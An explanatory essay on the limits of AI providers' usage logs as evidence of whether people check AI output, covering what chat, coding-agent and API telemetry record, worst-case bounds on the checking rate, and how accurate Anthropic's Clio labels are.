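# What AI providers' usage logs can and cannot show about whether people check AI output

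## What providers record and what counts as checking

Companies that run AI chatbots keep usage logs, which hold the prompts people type, the model's responses, and any actions or clicks the product captures. Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Microsoft (Copilot) publish studies of their own logs, and much of what the public knows about everyday AI use comes from these studies. Readers often also want to get an idea from them of how much AI output people check before relying on it.

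Downstream checking means anything a person does to find out whether AI output is right or fit for use. People may do it inside the product, by asking the chatbot where a figure came from, or after leaving it, by looking the figure up. The log mostly stops when the user takes the output elsewhere, so a provider can count drafts precisely and still know little about what happens to them afterward.

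### The published studies

The researchers behind these studies generally do not read the conversations. A language model labels each one, and the researchers work with the totals. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) introduced the tool that does this for Claude, which the company now calls Anthropic Insights. What the studies count varies a good deal:

- Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, took one message from each of about 1.1 million consumer conversations. They counted messages by topic, by work or non-work purpose, and by whether the user was asking for information, wanting something done or expressing a feeling.
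- OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) carries similar counts forward to September 2026, for plans that individuals manage themselves.
- For business customers, OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* gives counts of active users, types of message, and output tokens (the chunks of text that a model generates).
- At Microsoft, Costa-Gomes and Spielman (2025), in *It's About Time*, sorted 37.5 million Copilot conversations by topic and intent, working from a summary of each. They left out enterprise and school accounts, GeekWire reported.
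- Counts, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI in the Enterprise*, turned to Microsoft's workplace product, M365 Copilot Chat. They sorted about 5.5 million sessions by what users intended and what work they were doing, and had a model judge whether each piece of work was complete.
- Anthropic (2026), in its AI Fluency Index, looked for 11 behaviours, such as checking facts and questioning the model's reasoning, in 9,830 conversations on Claude.ai.
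- In the June 2026 edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic sorted conversations by what they produced, by work, personal or coursework use, and by how much Claude decided on its own.
- Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and gives counts by kind of work, by who made the decisions and by apparent success.
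- Three outside groups put their own questions to roughly 250,000 Claude conversations, in a pilot that Anthropic described in August 2026. They counted the roles that people keep in the work, the feelings that people show, and the time that Claude appears to save.
- Anthropic's study of 5 November 2026 covers 207,049 sessions and concerns how researchers use Claude, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026).

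Logs from coding agents contain more than logs from chat. A coding agent is an AI system that reads files, edits code and runs commands over many steps, and a session is one continuous piece of work with it, from first instruction to last action. Anthropic found that a typical Claude Code session has about four turns between user and agent, and that each prompt sets off around ten actions. The logs include those actions, along with telemetry, meaning events that software records automatically, such as lines of code changed or an approval clicked. Anthropic tested its classifier's labels against the telemetry and found code changes in more than 90% of the sessions labeled as creating or modifying code. This is good evidence that files changed, but a count of changed lines doesn't show whether a person looked at the changes.

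### A contract clause, from request to dispatch

A manager who needs a clause for a supplier contract might ask a chatbot to draft it, copy the draft into the contract, read it, ask a lawyer about it, change two words and send the contract.

| Step | Does the provider see it? |
|---|---|
| She asks for the clause | Yes, as a prompt |
| The chatbot returns a draft | Yes, as a response |
| She copies the draft | Only if the product records the click |
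| She reads it | No |
| She asks a lawyer | No |
| She changes two words | Only if she makes the change in the chat |
| She sends the contract | No |

Everything an auditor would call review happens after the log ends. The log is therefore identical whether someone reviews the AI's draft or pastes it into a contract without reading it.

If the manager had gone back to the chat and asked whether the clause still holds when the supplier terminates early, the provider would have a record of the question. Visible checking is checking that leaves this kind of record. She asked a lawyer instead, which was probably the better check, but the log doesn't show it.

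The scheme of Chatterji and colleagues would probably classify her message as work, as writing, and as "doing". The Economic Index would classify the exchange as a work conversation that produced a document. Counts and colleagues use a US Labor Department list of work activities that includes preparing legal or regulatory documents, which fits her request. The Fluency Index would have excluded her conversation because it sampled only conversations with several exchanges. These labels could all be correct, but none would show the lawyer's involvement.

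The manager could take every step in Microsoft software: the chat in Copilot, the contract in Word, and the question to the lawyer in Outlook. But Counts and colleagues analyzed only the chats, and left out even the Copilot features that work directly on a document or an email thread.

### The acts that make up checking

"Checking" covers several acts, which catch different mistakes. A lawyer reading a draft contract catches a clause that names the wrong party, but may miss one that reads well and fails in court. The lawyer can also compare the draft with a source, such as the agreed terms, a statute or last year's contract. Testing means running the output to see what it does. Programmers do this routinely with code, but a lawyer can only imagine a dispute over a clause and work out who would win. Asking a colleague adds knowledge that the user lacks. Checking also includes editing the output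 and deciding whether to use it.

A person can do nearly all of this checking without typing anything into the chat. Anthropic acknowledges in the Fluency Index that users may check Claude's claims against what they already know, run the code, test an app elsewhere or share a draft with a colleague. The index is based on a list of 24 behaviours that its designers associate with safe and effective use of AI, and Anthropic could observe only 11 directly. The other 13 happen outside the chat interface, and Anthropic calls them arguably some of the most consequential.

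We can't estimate the share of checking that logs capture from the 11 visible behaviours out of 24, because the list doesn't account for how often people do each one. Many of the 24 also aren't checks. For example, the visible ones include clarifying a goal and specifying a format, which are ways of giving instructions, and the hidden ones include being honest about AI's role in the work. Anthropic groups only three of the visible behaviours under evaluation: identifying missing context, checking facts and questioning the model's reasoning.

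The assumption that people read AI output is weak when the output comes from agents. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reading everything their Claude agents produce would take even the company's non-technical employees half the work week. Anthropic is an extreme case, and staff there have responded by building tools to monitor agents' work. But where agents produce more than people have time to read, some of the output goes unread or half-read, and a log of what the agent wrote doesn't show whether anyone read it.

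Readers mistake editing for checking more easily than any other act, because editing leaves marks. The manager's two words might be the lawyer's correction of a serious flaw, or they might equally be "shall" changed to "will" twice to suit the company's preference, by someone who never asked whether the clause was enforceable. A lawyer can also spend an hour on a draft, find nothing wrong and return it unchanged. A count of edits therefore includes cosmetic changes and misses careful checks that found nothing to fix.

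In the logs, "editing" often means that the AI edits the person's text. About two-thirds of the writing messages that Chatterji and colleagues classified asked ChatGPT to modify text the user had supplied, for example by editing, critiquing or translating it. In the Microsoft data, almost a quarter of all prompts were requests to edit text. Neither figure measures how often people correct AI output. Even when a user asks for changes to what the model wrote, the request may reflect taste rather than checking. Anthropic gives the example of someone who has Claude edit an email and then asks for it to be more casual. It classifies that pattern as automated use, the category for tasks that people hand over with little or no input of their own.

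A good result does not prove that anyone checked, either, and the more accurate the model, the weaker the evidence a good result provides. If a chatbot gets nineteen clauses in twenty right, a manager who forwards all twenty unread still sends nineteen good ones, and her results differ from a careful colleague's only on the twentieth.

Anthropic's study of Claude Code counts a session as a "verified success" if a model judges from the transcript that the user got what they set out to get, and the transcript contains at least one hard sign of it: matching commits (saved changes to a codebase), passing tests, or the user saying so. People in software-related occupations reached this standard in about 30% of their sessions. "Verified" describes the evidence available to the model classifying the session. A coding agent can run the tests and commit the code by itself, so a session may qualify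 without a person having inspected any of the code. The user's own confirmation is better evidence of attention, but it also depends on how readily the user gives it. Anthropic suggests that managers may score slightly higher partly because they are more likely to say when they get what they asked for.

The 70% of sessions that miss the standard do not show how often people fail to check AI output. They could easily include sessions where a developer tested the code thoroughly elsewhere and never returned to report the result.

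### Why the logs carry so much weight

People are handing AI larger pieces of work. Among OpenAI's business customers, Codex, the company's coding agent, produced 64% of the combined output of Codex and ChatGPT by June 2026, measured in tokens. OpenAI also reports that the number of weekly business users of Codex had grown 108-fold in legal work since February, compared with fivefold in engineering. Growth that fast usually starts from a small base, so it is better evidence of direction than of volume. OpenAI says software came first because tests make code easier to verify, whereas much other knowledge work lacks clear criteria for judging a result. If so, delegation is now spreading into fields where checking depends more on reading and on asking someone who knows, which logs don't record.

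Stanford University's Social and Language Technologies Lab, one of the outside groups in Anthropic's pilot, found that in over half of the Claude conversations it studied, people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. They were most likely to do so when they wanted professional guidance, particularly on legal or financial questions.

Few other records of AI use are nearly as large as these logs. By July 2025, ChatGPT's users were sending 18 billion messages a week, and OpenAI called its study of them the most comprehensive yet of actual consumer use. Logs also record behaviour directly, whereas people surveyed about whether they check AI output may misremember or flatter themselves. But outsiders can seldom test a company's conclusions from its logs because, as Anthropic acknowledges, only a handful of labs hold data on real-world AI use.

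People sometimes read more into the published figures than they show. The June Economic Index reported that 93% of Claude conversations produced an "artifact", by which Anthropic meant any primary output, even an explanation in the chat window. The Free Press Journal's *AI Adoption Soars as Anthropic Report Highlights Productivity Gains* (2026) described this as 93% of conversations "producing useful outcomes", although nobody had measured usefulness. The Fluency Index found somewhat less fact-checking and questioning inside conversations that produced things like code and documents. The Decoder covered this finding under a headline about polished output making users less likely to check for errors. Its article, but not the headline, included Anthropic's caution that people might be evaluating the work outside the chat.

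Logs are also used to support the more reassuring view that people do oversee AI output. Summarising the Stanford group's results, Anthropic wrote that people "usually direct and oversee the work", and that they usually adapted Claude's output rather than using it verbatim. A conversation can show somebody steering a draft through several versions, but not what they finally sent or whether they read it first, because that happens after the conversation.

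Anthropic has been fairly open about this limit. The June Economic Index says that the company had "previously lacked visibility into Claude's impact outside of user sessions", and that "usage data only carries so much information". Those remarks introduced and defended a new survey, whose answers Anthropic links to respondents' logs, and they concern people's experience of AI at work more than whether people check its output. The Claude Code study, published the same month, says more directly, "We do not observe users' real-world outcomes". Anthropic says it cannot measure, among other things, whether anyone goes on to use the code from a session or throws it away.

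## Which acts of checking each product records, and what silence leaves open

The manager with the supplier contract left almost no trace of her checking, partly because she worked in a chat window. A programmer who asked for code in an editor would have left more. The software might have recorded that he accepted the code, whether he undid it, and how much of it was still in the file later. So anyone estimating checking from a log needs to know which product the log comes from. The API, through which other companies' software sends requests to a model, is last in the table because it shows the least.

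| Product | Acts of checking that can leave a trace | Other events on record | What the provider studies listed earlier use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Questions, challenges and corrections that the user types | Ratings | Text, rounds of exchange, tokens, active time |
| Office assistant | Questions and corrections that the user types | Prompts submitted; some actions, such as adding a slide | Text of chat sessions only |
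| Code editor | Rejecting or undoing an edit; questions in the chat panel | Accepting, inserting, clicking Copy; lines added; pull requests | None of them covers it |
| Coding agent | Corrections, interruptions, refused actions, tests run in the session | Approvals, commits, lines changed | Transcripts, commits, code changes |
| API | Only what the customer's software puts into a request | Individual actions that the model requests | Little; a separate study covers single actions |

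### What the records contain

In chat, a typed question or correction is almost the only act of checking that leaves a record. For the June 2026 Economic Index, Anthropic measured conversations by rounds of exchange, tokens and active time, and reported nothing about copying or downloading. The company may record those clicks without publishing them. Either way, outsiders can't tell which drafts people copied or downloaded and which they ignored.

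Active time in chat might serve as a rough proxy for reading time, but it presumably includes some typing, and it leaves out time spent reading a draft in Word. Anthropic found that women in its survey sample spent more active minutes in chat than men in similar occupations, and took this as a sign of more collaborative use.

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is closer to a judgment of the output. It also makes Anthropic store the whole conversation as feedback, according to the privacy policy quoted in ConductAtlas' *Feedback Triggers Full Conversation Storage*. But a rating shows only that the user had an opinion, not that they checked the output, since people can form an opinion of a contract clause from its tone alone.

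Usage data from office assistants adds some evidence of use. Microsoft lets companies export metrics from Microsoft 365 Copilot, including the number of times users added a slide or image to a presentation with the assistant. In 2026 Microsoft announced more counts, including actions taken in the Copilot app, the Edge browser and OneNote. These counts can show that output went into a document, which a chat transcript can't, but they don't show whether anyone read the slide before presenting it.

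Code editors record much more. GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting company, publishes exact definitions of the metrics for its assistant, GitHub Copilot. It counts an acceptance when the user applies a block of code to a file, inserts it at the cursor or into the terminal, or clicks the Copy button. It doesn't count selecting the same code and pressing Ctrl+C, so two people can copy the same code and leave different records. An older set of GitHub metrics counted copying and inserting separately, which was more useful for studying whether people check the output. Inserted code goes into the file the developer is working on, whereas copied code can go anywhere, including a scratch file where the developer tries it out first.

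GitHub tells administrators that a rising acceptance rate suggests increasing trust and usefulness. That may well be right, but a developer who trusts the suggestions more may accept more of them and check fewer. A rejection is better evidence than an acceptance that the developer looked at the suggestion, although it doesn't show how closely.

Microsoft's VS Code editor can also track an edit after the user accepts it. Microsoft's *Monitor agent usage with OpenTelemetry* lists counts of accepted and rejected edits, the outcome for each file, and a "survival" score from 0 to 1 for how similar the text remains to what the AI wrote. A low score suggests that someone reworked the code. A high score could mean that someone checked the code and found nothing to change, or that no one checked it.

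GitHub's metrics also cover pull requests, which programmers use to submit changes for review before merging them into a project. A person who reviews those changes is clearly checking them. But an AI, Copilot code review, can also do the reviewing, and an organization can have it assigned automatically. GitHub counts people who requested a Copilot review or applied one of its suggestions separately from people who did neither but had a pull request reviewed by Copilot. An analyst who wants to count reviews as checking has to find out whether a person or an AI did them.

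A coding agent's records go to more than one place. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, Claude Code sends Anthropic the user's prompts and the model's outputs, along with operational metrics that leave out code and file paths. Anthropic's *Monitoring* describes a separate stream of events sent to a collector that the customer sets up. This stream omits the text of prompts and responses unless the customer switches it on. The exported data can include commits, pull requests and lines changed, which the monitoring company Dynatrace shows its clients on a dashboard. They also include permission decisions and, according to Anthropic, record whether a setting, an automated script or the user made each one.

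An employer may hold a fuller record of what its staff clicked than the provider releases to outsiders. Anthropic also has records of some of these events. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports how often users let Claude Code act without approval and how often they interrupt it. An approval shows that someone let an action go ahead, but not that they examined the result.

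### Why the API shows least

A legal software company might build a drafting tool on Claude through the API. When the manager asks that tool for her clause, Anthropic receives only what the software company chose to put in the request. She reads and corrects the draft in the software company's tool, and perhaps presses a button that sends it to a lawyer. Anthropic receives none of this unless the software includes it in a later request. Anthropic acknowledges that an agent that appears to run by itself at the API level may have human review downstream that Anthropic can't observe. It also can't tell whether the financial trades that Claude orders through the API take place.

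Anthropic also has "no reliable way" to group separate API requests into sessions. This can hide checking, because people often check an answer by going back to it. If the manager asks the drafting tool whether her clause survives early termination, and the software sends that question as a new request without the earlier exchange, Anthropic receives two legal queries with nothing to link them. In a chat log, the same question would count as visible checking.

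Anthropic analyzed 998,481 tool calls one at a time. A tool call is one use of a tool by the model, such as running a command or sending a message. An agent that edits a file two hundred times makes two hundred tool calls, while one that books a table may make three, so long software jobs count for more in the sample than short tasks. Nobody can calculate from these figures what share of outputs people checked, because the data don't show where one piece of work ends and the next begins.

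About 73% of the tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds because its manual validation found that Claude sometimes saw involvement where there was none. Transcripts often contain text from people who aren't steering the work, such as a message that the model is moderating. But the upper bound covers only involvement visible in the request. A lawyer reviewing drafts at the software company's end would raise the true share without affecting the 73%. The share of API actions that a person reviews could therefore be higher or lower than 73%.

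### Different users, identical logs

Code editors record the most about what happens to output, but even in their logs a careful checker can look the same as someone who never reads it. Suppose two developers ask for the same function, which calculates late-payment charges. Both apply the code, save the file and get their pull requests merged, and six months later the code is unchanged in both projects. One developer read every line and compared the results with three invoices worked out by hand, while the other applied the code without reading it. The acceptance count, the lines added and the survival score are the same for both.

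A careful developer can even leave less of a record than a careless one. If she copies the suggested code with Ctrl+C and tries it in a scratch file before typing her own version, she has accepted nothing under GitHub's definitions, and the record looks as if she ignored the suggestion.

Collecting the same log from more developers wouldn't help, because it would add more pairs like this one. Economists call this an identification problem, as distinct from sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows. Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, sets out the standard treatment, partial identification, in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (2026), and has worked on it since the late 1980s. The analyst first works out every answer the data allow without assumptions about the missing cases, then adds assumptions one at a time so that readers can see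 how much the conclusion depends on each one.

### Worst-case bounds on the checking rate

In a hypothetical log of 1,000 chat conversations, 150 show checking and 20 show unchecked use. A conversation might show unchecked use because the user came back to complain that a client had found a mistake in a letter the user hadn't read before sending. The other 830 are silent conversations, meaning that they show neither.

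If *s* stands for the share of silent conversations in which the person did check, then

checking rate = 0.15 + 0.83 × *s*

The log contains no information about *s*, which can be anything from 0 to 1. The rate could therefore be anywhere from 15%, if nobody checked in the silent conversations, to 98%, if everybody did. Manski shows that the width of such a range equals the share of cases with missing outcomes, which here is 83%.

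A larger sample doesn't narrow the range. With 1,000 conversations, the 15% has a sampling error of about two points either way. With a million, the error would be less than a tenth of a point, but the checking rate would still lie between 15% and 98%. Provider studies often cover hundreds of thousands of conversations or more, so their counts of visible behavior are very precise.

The bottom of the range is the rate of visible checking, so a published figure for that rate is a useful minimum, provided that the model classified the conversations correctly. The top is 100% minus the rate of visible unchecked use. People seldom say that they used something without reading it, so the top will nearly always be close to 100%, and a log of this kind can almost never show that checking is rare.

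Some statisticians have found bounds like these too wide to be worth reporting. William Cochran, who helped propose a similar worst-case approach to survey non-response in 1954, later played it down for that reason, as Manski recounts. Jiang and Ding (2018), in *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification*, also call worst-case bounds "often too wide to be informative" and try to narrow them. A range of 15% to 98% is close to useless as an estimate of how much people check, but it is more useful for judging someone else's estimate. If a consultant concludes from this log that 40% of users check, 25 of those percentage points come from the consultant's assumptions rather than the log.

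Most readers want to know something narrower, which is how many of the outputs people actually used were checked first. The log leaves this even more uncertain, because it usually doesn't show which outputs people used. The 150 people who visibly checked may all have found faults and thrown the output away. The only outputs known to be in use would then be the 20 unchecked ones, and if people checked none of the silent outputs they used, the rate would be zero. The rate could still be as high as 98%, if people used every output and checked all but those 20.

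This lower bound of zero matters in practice. People check drafts partly to find the bad ones, so checked outputs could easily go unused more often than the rest. If half of the 150 were used, the lower bound would be 75 out of 925, or about 8%. Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, treats this as a separate problem, in which the data lack both the outcome (here, checking) and the condition that defines the group of interest (here, use).

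### Trends, and people who change products

Usage logs can't establish whether people are checking AI output more or less over time, let alone how much they check. Even if visible checking falls year after year, unseen checking could have risen over the same period, and a log wouldn't record the increase.

Suppose a company's staff check the chatbot's output inside the chat in 30% of conversations one year, and only outside the chat in another 20%. The next year, the company introduces a review step before documents go out. Staff stop asking the chatbot to double-check itself, so checking inside the chat falls to 20% of conversations, while checking only outside it rises to 45%. Total checking rises from 50% to 65%, but the provider's log shows a drop of a third.

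Without information about unseen checking, the change in total checking could be anything from a fall of 80 points to a rise of 70, even if the log contains no unchecked use. Visible checking fell by ten points, so total checking fell only if unseen checking rose by less than ten. Anyone who claims a decline should be able to explain why that is likely.

What a product records can also change from year to year. GitHub warns that some editors and users send no data on lines of code until they upgrade, and that its definitions may change as Copilot develops. Trends in such a metric therefore partly reflect software updates.

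Visible interaction can fall sharply when work moves from one product to another. In Anthropic's June 2026 Economic Index, the median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and Cowork, the company's product for longer tasks that Claude carries out as an agent. The median Claude Code session that produced a blog post contained a single human prompt.

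Anthropic describes the requests behind these posts as similar in both settings, so the gap doesn't seem to come from different kinds of post. The choice of model doesn't explain the general pattern either. Anthropic rated how much Claude decided on its own, on a scale from 1 to 5, across all types of output, and Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher when only conversations with its Sonnet model were compared.

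Many of those 13 rounds will be about taste, such as a request for a different title. But in each one, the writer could question a claim where the provider would see it. In a session with one prompt, the writer has no such chance after the draft appears. The writer may then go through the finished file line by line or publish it unchanged.

Suppose writers check 60% of their posts whichever product they use, and half of that checking is visible in chat but only a tenth in Claude Code. The visible rate is then 30% in chat and 6% in Claude Code. If everyone starts in chat and half of them move to Claude Code, the overall visible rate drops from 30% to 18%, although nobody has changed how much they check.

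Anthropic's comparison doesn't show that this is happening. People who write blog posts in a coding tool are probably unusual, and those who hand over a whole article in one prompt may well check less. The logs are consistent with both explanations. An analyst can report each product separately so that a shift between products isn't mistaken for a change in behavior, but unseen checking can still change within each product.

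### Assumptions that would narrow the range

Narrowing the range of 15% to 98% requires assumptions, and under Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility", stronger assumptions make the conclusion less credible. Some of the assumptions available here are strong enough to reduce the range to a single number.

Treating silence as a lack of checking gives 15%. Anyone who reports the visible rate as "the share of users who check" is making this assumption. The assumption isn't credible for chat, where many ways of checking leave no trace. It would be more reasonable for a product that kept the whole job inside it, including the source documents, the draft and the reviewer's sign-off.

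Researchers with missing data often assume that the missing cases resemble the observed ones, a condition known as "missing at random". Of the 170 conversations that weren't silent, 150 showed checking, so this assumption gives an overall rate of 88%, a very different number. That rate is hard to believe, because these conversations weren't silent mainly *because* the user did some checking in the chat, which makes them a poor guide to the rest. Manski argues that the assumption is rarely credible for data that researchers collect by passive observation, such as usage logs. He also points out in his 2003 book that the data can never refute it.

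A weaker assumption, that people in silent conversations checked no more often than people in the others, is much easier to accept. It seems safe given how the other conversations came to be visible, and it lowers the top of the range from 98% to 88%. The bottom stays at 15%, so the range is still wide.

Comparing groups can narrow the range further. Manski gives the example of three clinicians whose records put their patients' survival rates at 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100%. If the true rate is the same for all three, it must lie between 50% and 60%, where the ranges overlap. An analyst could treat three AI products the same way if people checked equally often in each. That is doubtful for chat and coding agents, which people plainly use differently. The assumption would be much more credible if an employer randomly assigned staff to two versions of one product that differed only in how much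 they recorded. It can also be partly tested, since it must be wrong if the ranges don't overlap.

Timestamps can show that a developer accepted code before reading it, given a modest assumption about reading speed. If he accepts 400 lines two seconds after they appear, he can't have read them. But he may read them later, so a fast acceptance doesn't establish that he used the code unchecked.

Knowing why a conversation is silent can also narrow the range. In a study of HIV prevalence in Malawi, Jiang and Ding narrow worst-case bounds by using information about why data are missing. Chatbot conversations also go silent for different reasons, since some users take the draft away and work on it while others give up on it. Suppose an employer's document records showed that staff used all 150 of the visibly checked outputs and only 300 of the 830 silent ones. Then people would have checked between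 150 and 450 of the 470 outputs in use, or 32% to 96%. The range is still wide, but its lower end is no longer zero. This calculation relies on the document records being complete, which an employer can test for its own staff but a provider usually can't.

New data on the silent cases would narrow the range most. Manski observes in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* that richer data can ease the conflict between strong conclusions and credible ones, though not remove it. Suppose a provider asks a random sample of the people behind silent conversations whether they checked the output. Half of them answer, and half of those say yes. Any number of the people who didn't answer may have checked, so the share of silent conversations with checking lies between 25% and 75%, and the overall rate lies between 36% and 77%. That range is half as wide as the original, assuming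 the people who answered remembered correctly and told the truth.

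## How Clio classifies conversations and how far to trust its labels

In the hypothetical log of 1,000 conversations, 150 showed checking, so the checking rate was at least 15%. That minimum depends on how accurate the labels are. The model that assigns them can count a request for a shorter clause as a check, or miss a check phrased as a new question. Anthropic has published most of the workings of Clio, its labeling tool, along with tests of Clio's accuracy and, more recently, warnings about what those tests leave out.

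### From a conversation to a named cluster

Clio analyzes a sample of conversations, which Anthropic has drawn in two ways. For its 2024 overview of how people use Claude, it picked a million conversations at random, so long and short conversations had the same chance of inclusion. For a comparison between languages, it picked Claude's responses at random and took the conversations they came from, which favors long conversations because they contain more responses. The sampling method would affect an estimate of how often conversations show checking. Suppose checking is visible in 5% of conversations with two responses and 25% of conversations with ten, and each kind makes up half of all conversations. Sampling by conversation would give a rate of 15%, and sampling by response would give about 22%.

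Clio then answers a set of questions, called facets, about each conversation. One facet might be the task the user wants done. Software computes a few facets directly, such as the number of turns. In 2024, Claude 3 Haiku answered the others by reading the transcript. It was told to answer in at most two sentences, leave out names and other proper nouns, and assume neither good nor bad faith. Clio tallies the answers that are numbers or choices from a list and passes written answers to the next stage.

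A two-sentence summary has little room for detail. Claude might summarize the manager's conversation as a request to draft a clause for a supplier contract. If she had also asked whether the clause survives early termination, the summary could easily omit that question. Clio groups conversations using only the summaries, so the omitted question would not affect the grouping.

To group the summaries, Clio converts each one into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings are close together. It then runs k-means, a standard algorithm that starts with *k* center points, assigns each summary to the nearest one, moves each center to the average position of its summaries, and repeats the last two steps until the groups settle. Researchers choose *k*, which can be in the thousands. Anthropic keeps the exact values secret because they would help abusers work out how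 much coordinated activity would go unnoticed. K-means returns *k* groups even if the data have no natural groups. Anthropic describes the types of conversation as a continuum, so the boundaries between groups are partly arbitrary.

Claude also names the clusters. In 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet read 50 summaries from inside each cluster and 50 similar ones from just outside it, then wrote a two-sentence description and a name of up to ten words. It sorted the clusters under broader headings and named those too. Claude therefore based the top headings on cluster names it had written from its own summaries.

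Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts, and a model removes any remaining description that contains private information. Anthropic tested these safeguards on 5,000 conversations, using a model to rate how identifying each text was. About 10% of the raw conversations contained private information, compared with 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. Because Clio discards small clusters, a study of checking may miss unusual ways of checking.

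Anthropic estimated in 2024 that running the whole Clio process on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent per conversation.

### The 2024 tests

Anthropic's reviewers read 200 conversations alongside Claude's summaries of them. Half were chosen at random, and the company's safety filters had flagged the other half. The summaries were accurate for 93% of the random conversations and 98% of the flagged ones. Most failures involved long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some of the user's requests. A summary of a long drafting session could therefore omit a question the user asked near the end to check the output.

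The reviewers also checked 5,904 assignments of conversations to clusters. The cluster names were accurate for 99% of the clusters from random conversations and 96% of those from flagged ones. On average, about 3% of the conversations in a cluster didn't clearly belong there. Many of these nearly fit, such as a stock analysis in a cluster about business case studies.

Reading samples from each stage can't show whether errors build up from one stage to the next, so Anthropic also tested Clio on synthetic conversations with known topics. Staff wrote 20 broad categories, such as financial planning, and Claude invented narrower topics within each. Claude then wrote prompts in 15 languages and continued the conversations as if it were answering real users. Clio summarized and clustered the resulting 19,476 conversations, then matched each cluster to one of the 20 categories. It put 94% of the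 conversations in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set about harmful subjects, it got 84% right. Anthropic attributes part of that drop to Claude's evasiveness, which probably also made the synthetic conversations worse.

This is a good result, but the task was fairly easy because Claude wrote each synthetic conversation to fit a topic, so the topic should be plain from the opening prompt. A check may be one line in a conversation of forty messages, and "is that right?" may be a check or a courtesy. Accurate topic labels are little evidence that Claude would find that line and interpret it correctly.

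One of the 2024 tests did involve a judgment. Claude rated how concerning each of the 200 conversations was on a scale from 1 to 5, and its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the reviewers' ratings, which means they put the conversations in much the same order. Because rank correlation measures only order, it would still be 0.84 if Claude had rated every conversation a point higher and the scale had room for it. A count of "concerning" conversations would then be badly inflated.

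The 2024 figures are for Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now several generations old. Newer models presumably classify transcripts more accurately, but the figures don't show by how much. The tests also measured how accurately Clio identifies topics, so repeating them with a newer model still wouldn't show how accurately it detects whether users check AI output.

### Anthropic's warnings in August 2026

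In its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), Anthropic tells outside researchers not to cite the 2024 paper's validation figures in support of facets about how the model behaved or how the user felt, which that paper never validated. The figures cover only facets about topic. Whether a user checked the output isn't a topic, so a facet about it needs its own test.

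If a facet requires an answer for every conversation, Claude will give one even when the text contains no evidence for it. Anthropic's example is a facet about users' attitudes to running. Claude might label someone who asks for book recommendations as disliking running, because they seem to prefer sitting down. A facet about how the user verified the response would have the same fault. If a manager typed only "thanks", Claude might answer that she read the draft and was satisfied with it. If the facet were about what the user failed to verify, Claude would report a failure in the same conversation. Anthropic advises adding an option such as "nothing notable", or first using a separate classifier to select the relevant conversations.

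Labels can also make behavior sound worse than it was. Under Claude's 2024 instructions for naming clusters, names that clearly described harmful behavior were "slightly preferred", which made sense for a tool that also helps Anthropic find abuse. Anthropic says that Claude also tends on its own to name a problem when asked to characterize a conversation. As a result, Claude may label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice" and a correct, unhedged answer "overconfidence". A cluster named for blind trust in AI output could therefore include many people who asked a simple question and got a correct answer.

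The size of a cluster is a poor measure of how common something is. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, because Claude words its summaries differently and k-means groups them differently. One run might put 6% of conversations in a cluster about verifying facts, and the next might put 4% there and the other 2% in a cluster about improving drafts. Clio also places each conversation in only one cluster, although Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that roughly 10% of Claude.ai conversations span several topics. If the manager drafts a clause and then tests it with questions, Clio will probably classify the conversation as drafting.

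Anthropic recommends measuring prevalence with categorical classifiers, which give every conversation a label from a fixed list. Researchers can then use the open-ended clusters to see what each category contains. When estimating how often people check AI output, a share from a fixed yes-or-no question deserves more weight than the size of a cluster, though the question can still be a bad one.

### Why badly worded questions survive

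Clio gives researchers category names, descriptions and percentages. Anthropic acknowledges that a poorly phrased question can lead Clio to put conversations into misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch because no one can read the conversations. With readable data, a researcher could check an odd count by opening twenty of the conversations behind it.

Suppose Clio uses the question "Did the user verify the response?" as a facet. Claude might answer yes whenever the user writes "looks good", which could put the share of users who verified at 22%. A stricter facet might count only users who requested a source, challenged a claim or described comparing the answer with something else, and give 7%. Both figures would look plausible, and a reader who saw only the 22% couldn't tell that about two-thirds of it came from polite replies.

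A bad question is easier to catch when its results are odd. Anthropic's staff reviewed every cluster from the 2026 pilot before passing it on, and they withheld one of the Oxford group's facets entirely because they strongly suspected that a misphrased question had produced misleading descriptions. An error that shifts a percentage from 7 to 22 is much harder for a reviewer to notice.

Researchers inside the company deal with this by rewriting a question many times over several weeks. The outside groups couldn't, because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review. Instead, they tested their questions on WildChat, where they could compare Claude's answers with the conversations. WildChat is a public collection of about a million conversations between OpenAI's models and users who got free access and agreed to have their chats published. Some questions that did well on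 WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude's own traffic.

Anthropic attributes this to WildChat's lean toward casual and creative use. In 2024 the company found that many WildChat users were asking for image-generator prompts. People have little reason to check such prompts for accuracy, so a practice run may contain very few real checks. If 1% of 500 practice conversations include one, the researcher has only five cases to test whether Claude can spot them. Ambiguous cases that are common in professional work may never come up. For example, a programmer who replies "this throws an error" could be reporting a check, complaining or requesting a fix. If the practice run includes no such reply, the researcher won't know how Claude will classify one in the real data.

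A classifier's accuracy can vary a lot with the text and the categories. Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) reports tests of one sentiment classifier on several public datasets. The classifier scored 92.4% on film reviews labeled positive or negative, and 67.6% on tweets labeled positive, negative or neutral.

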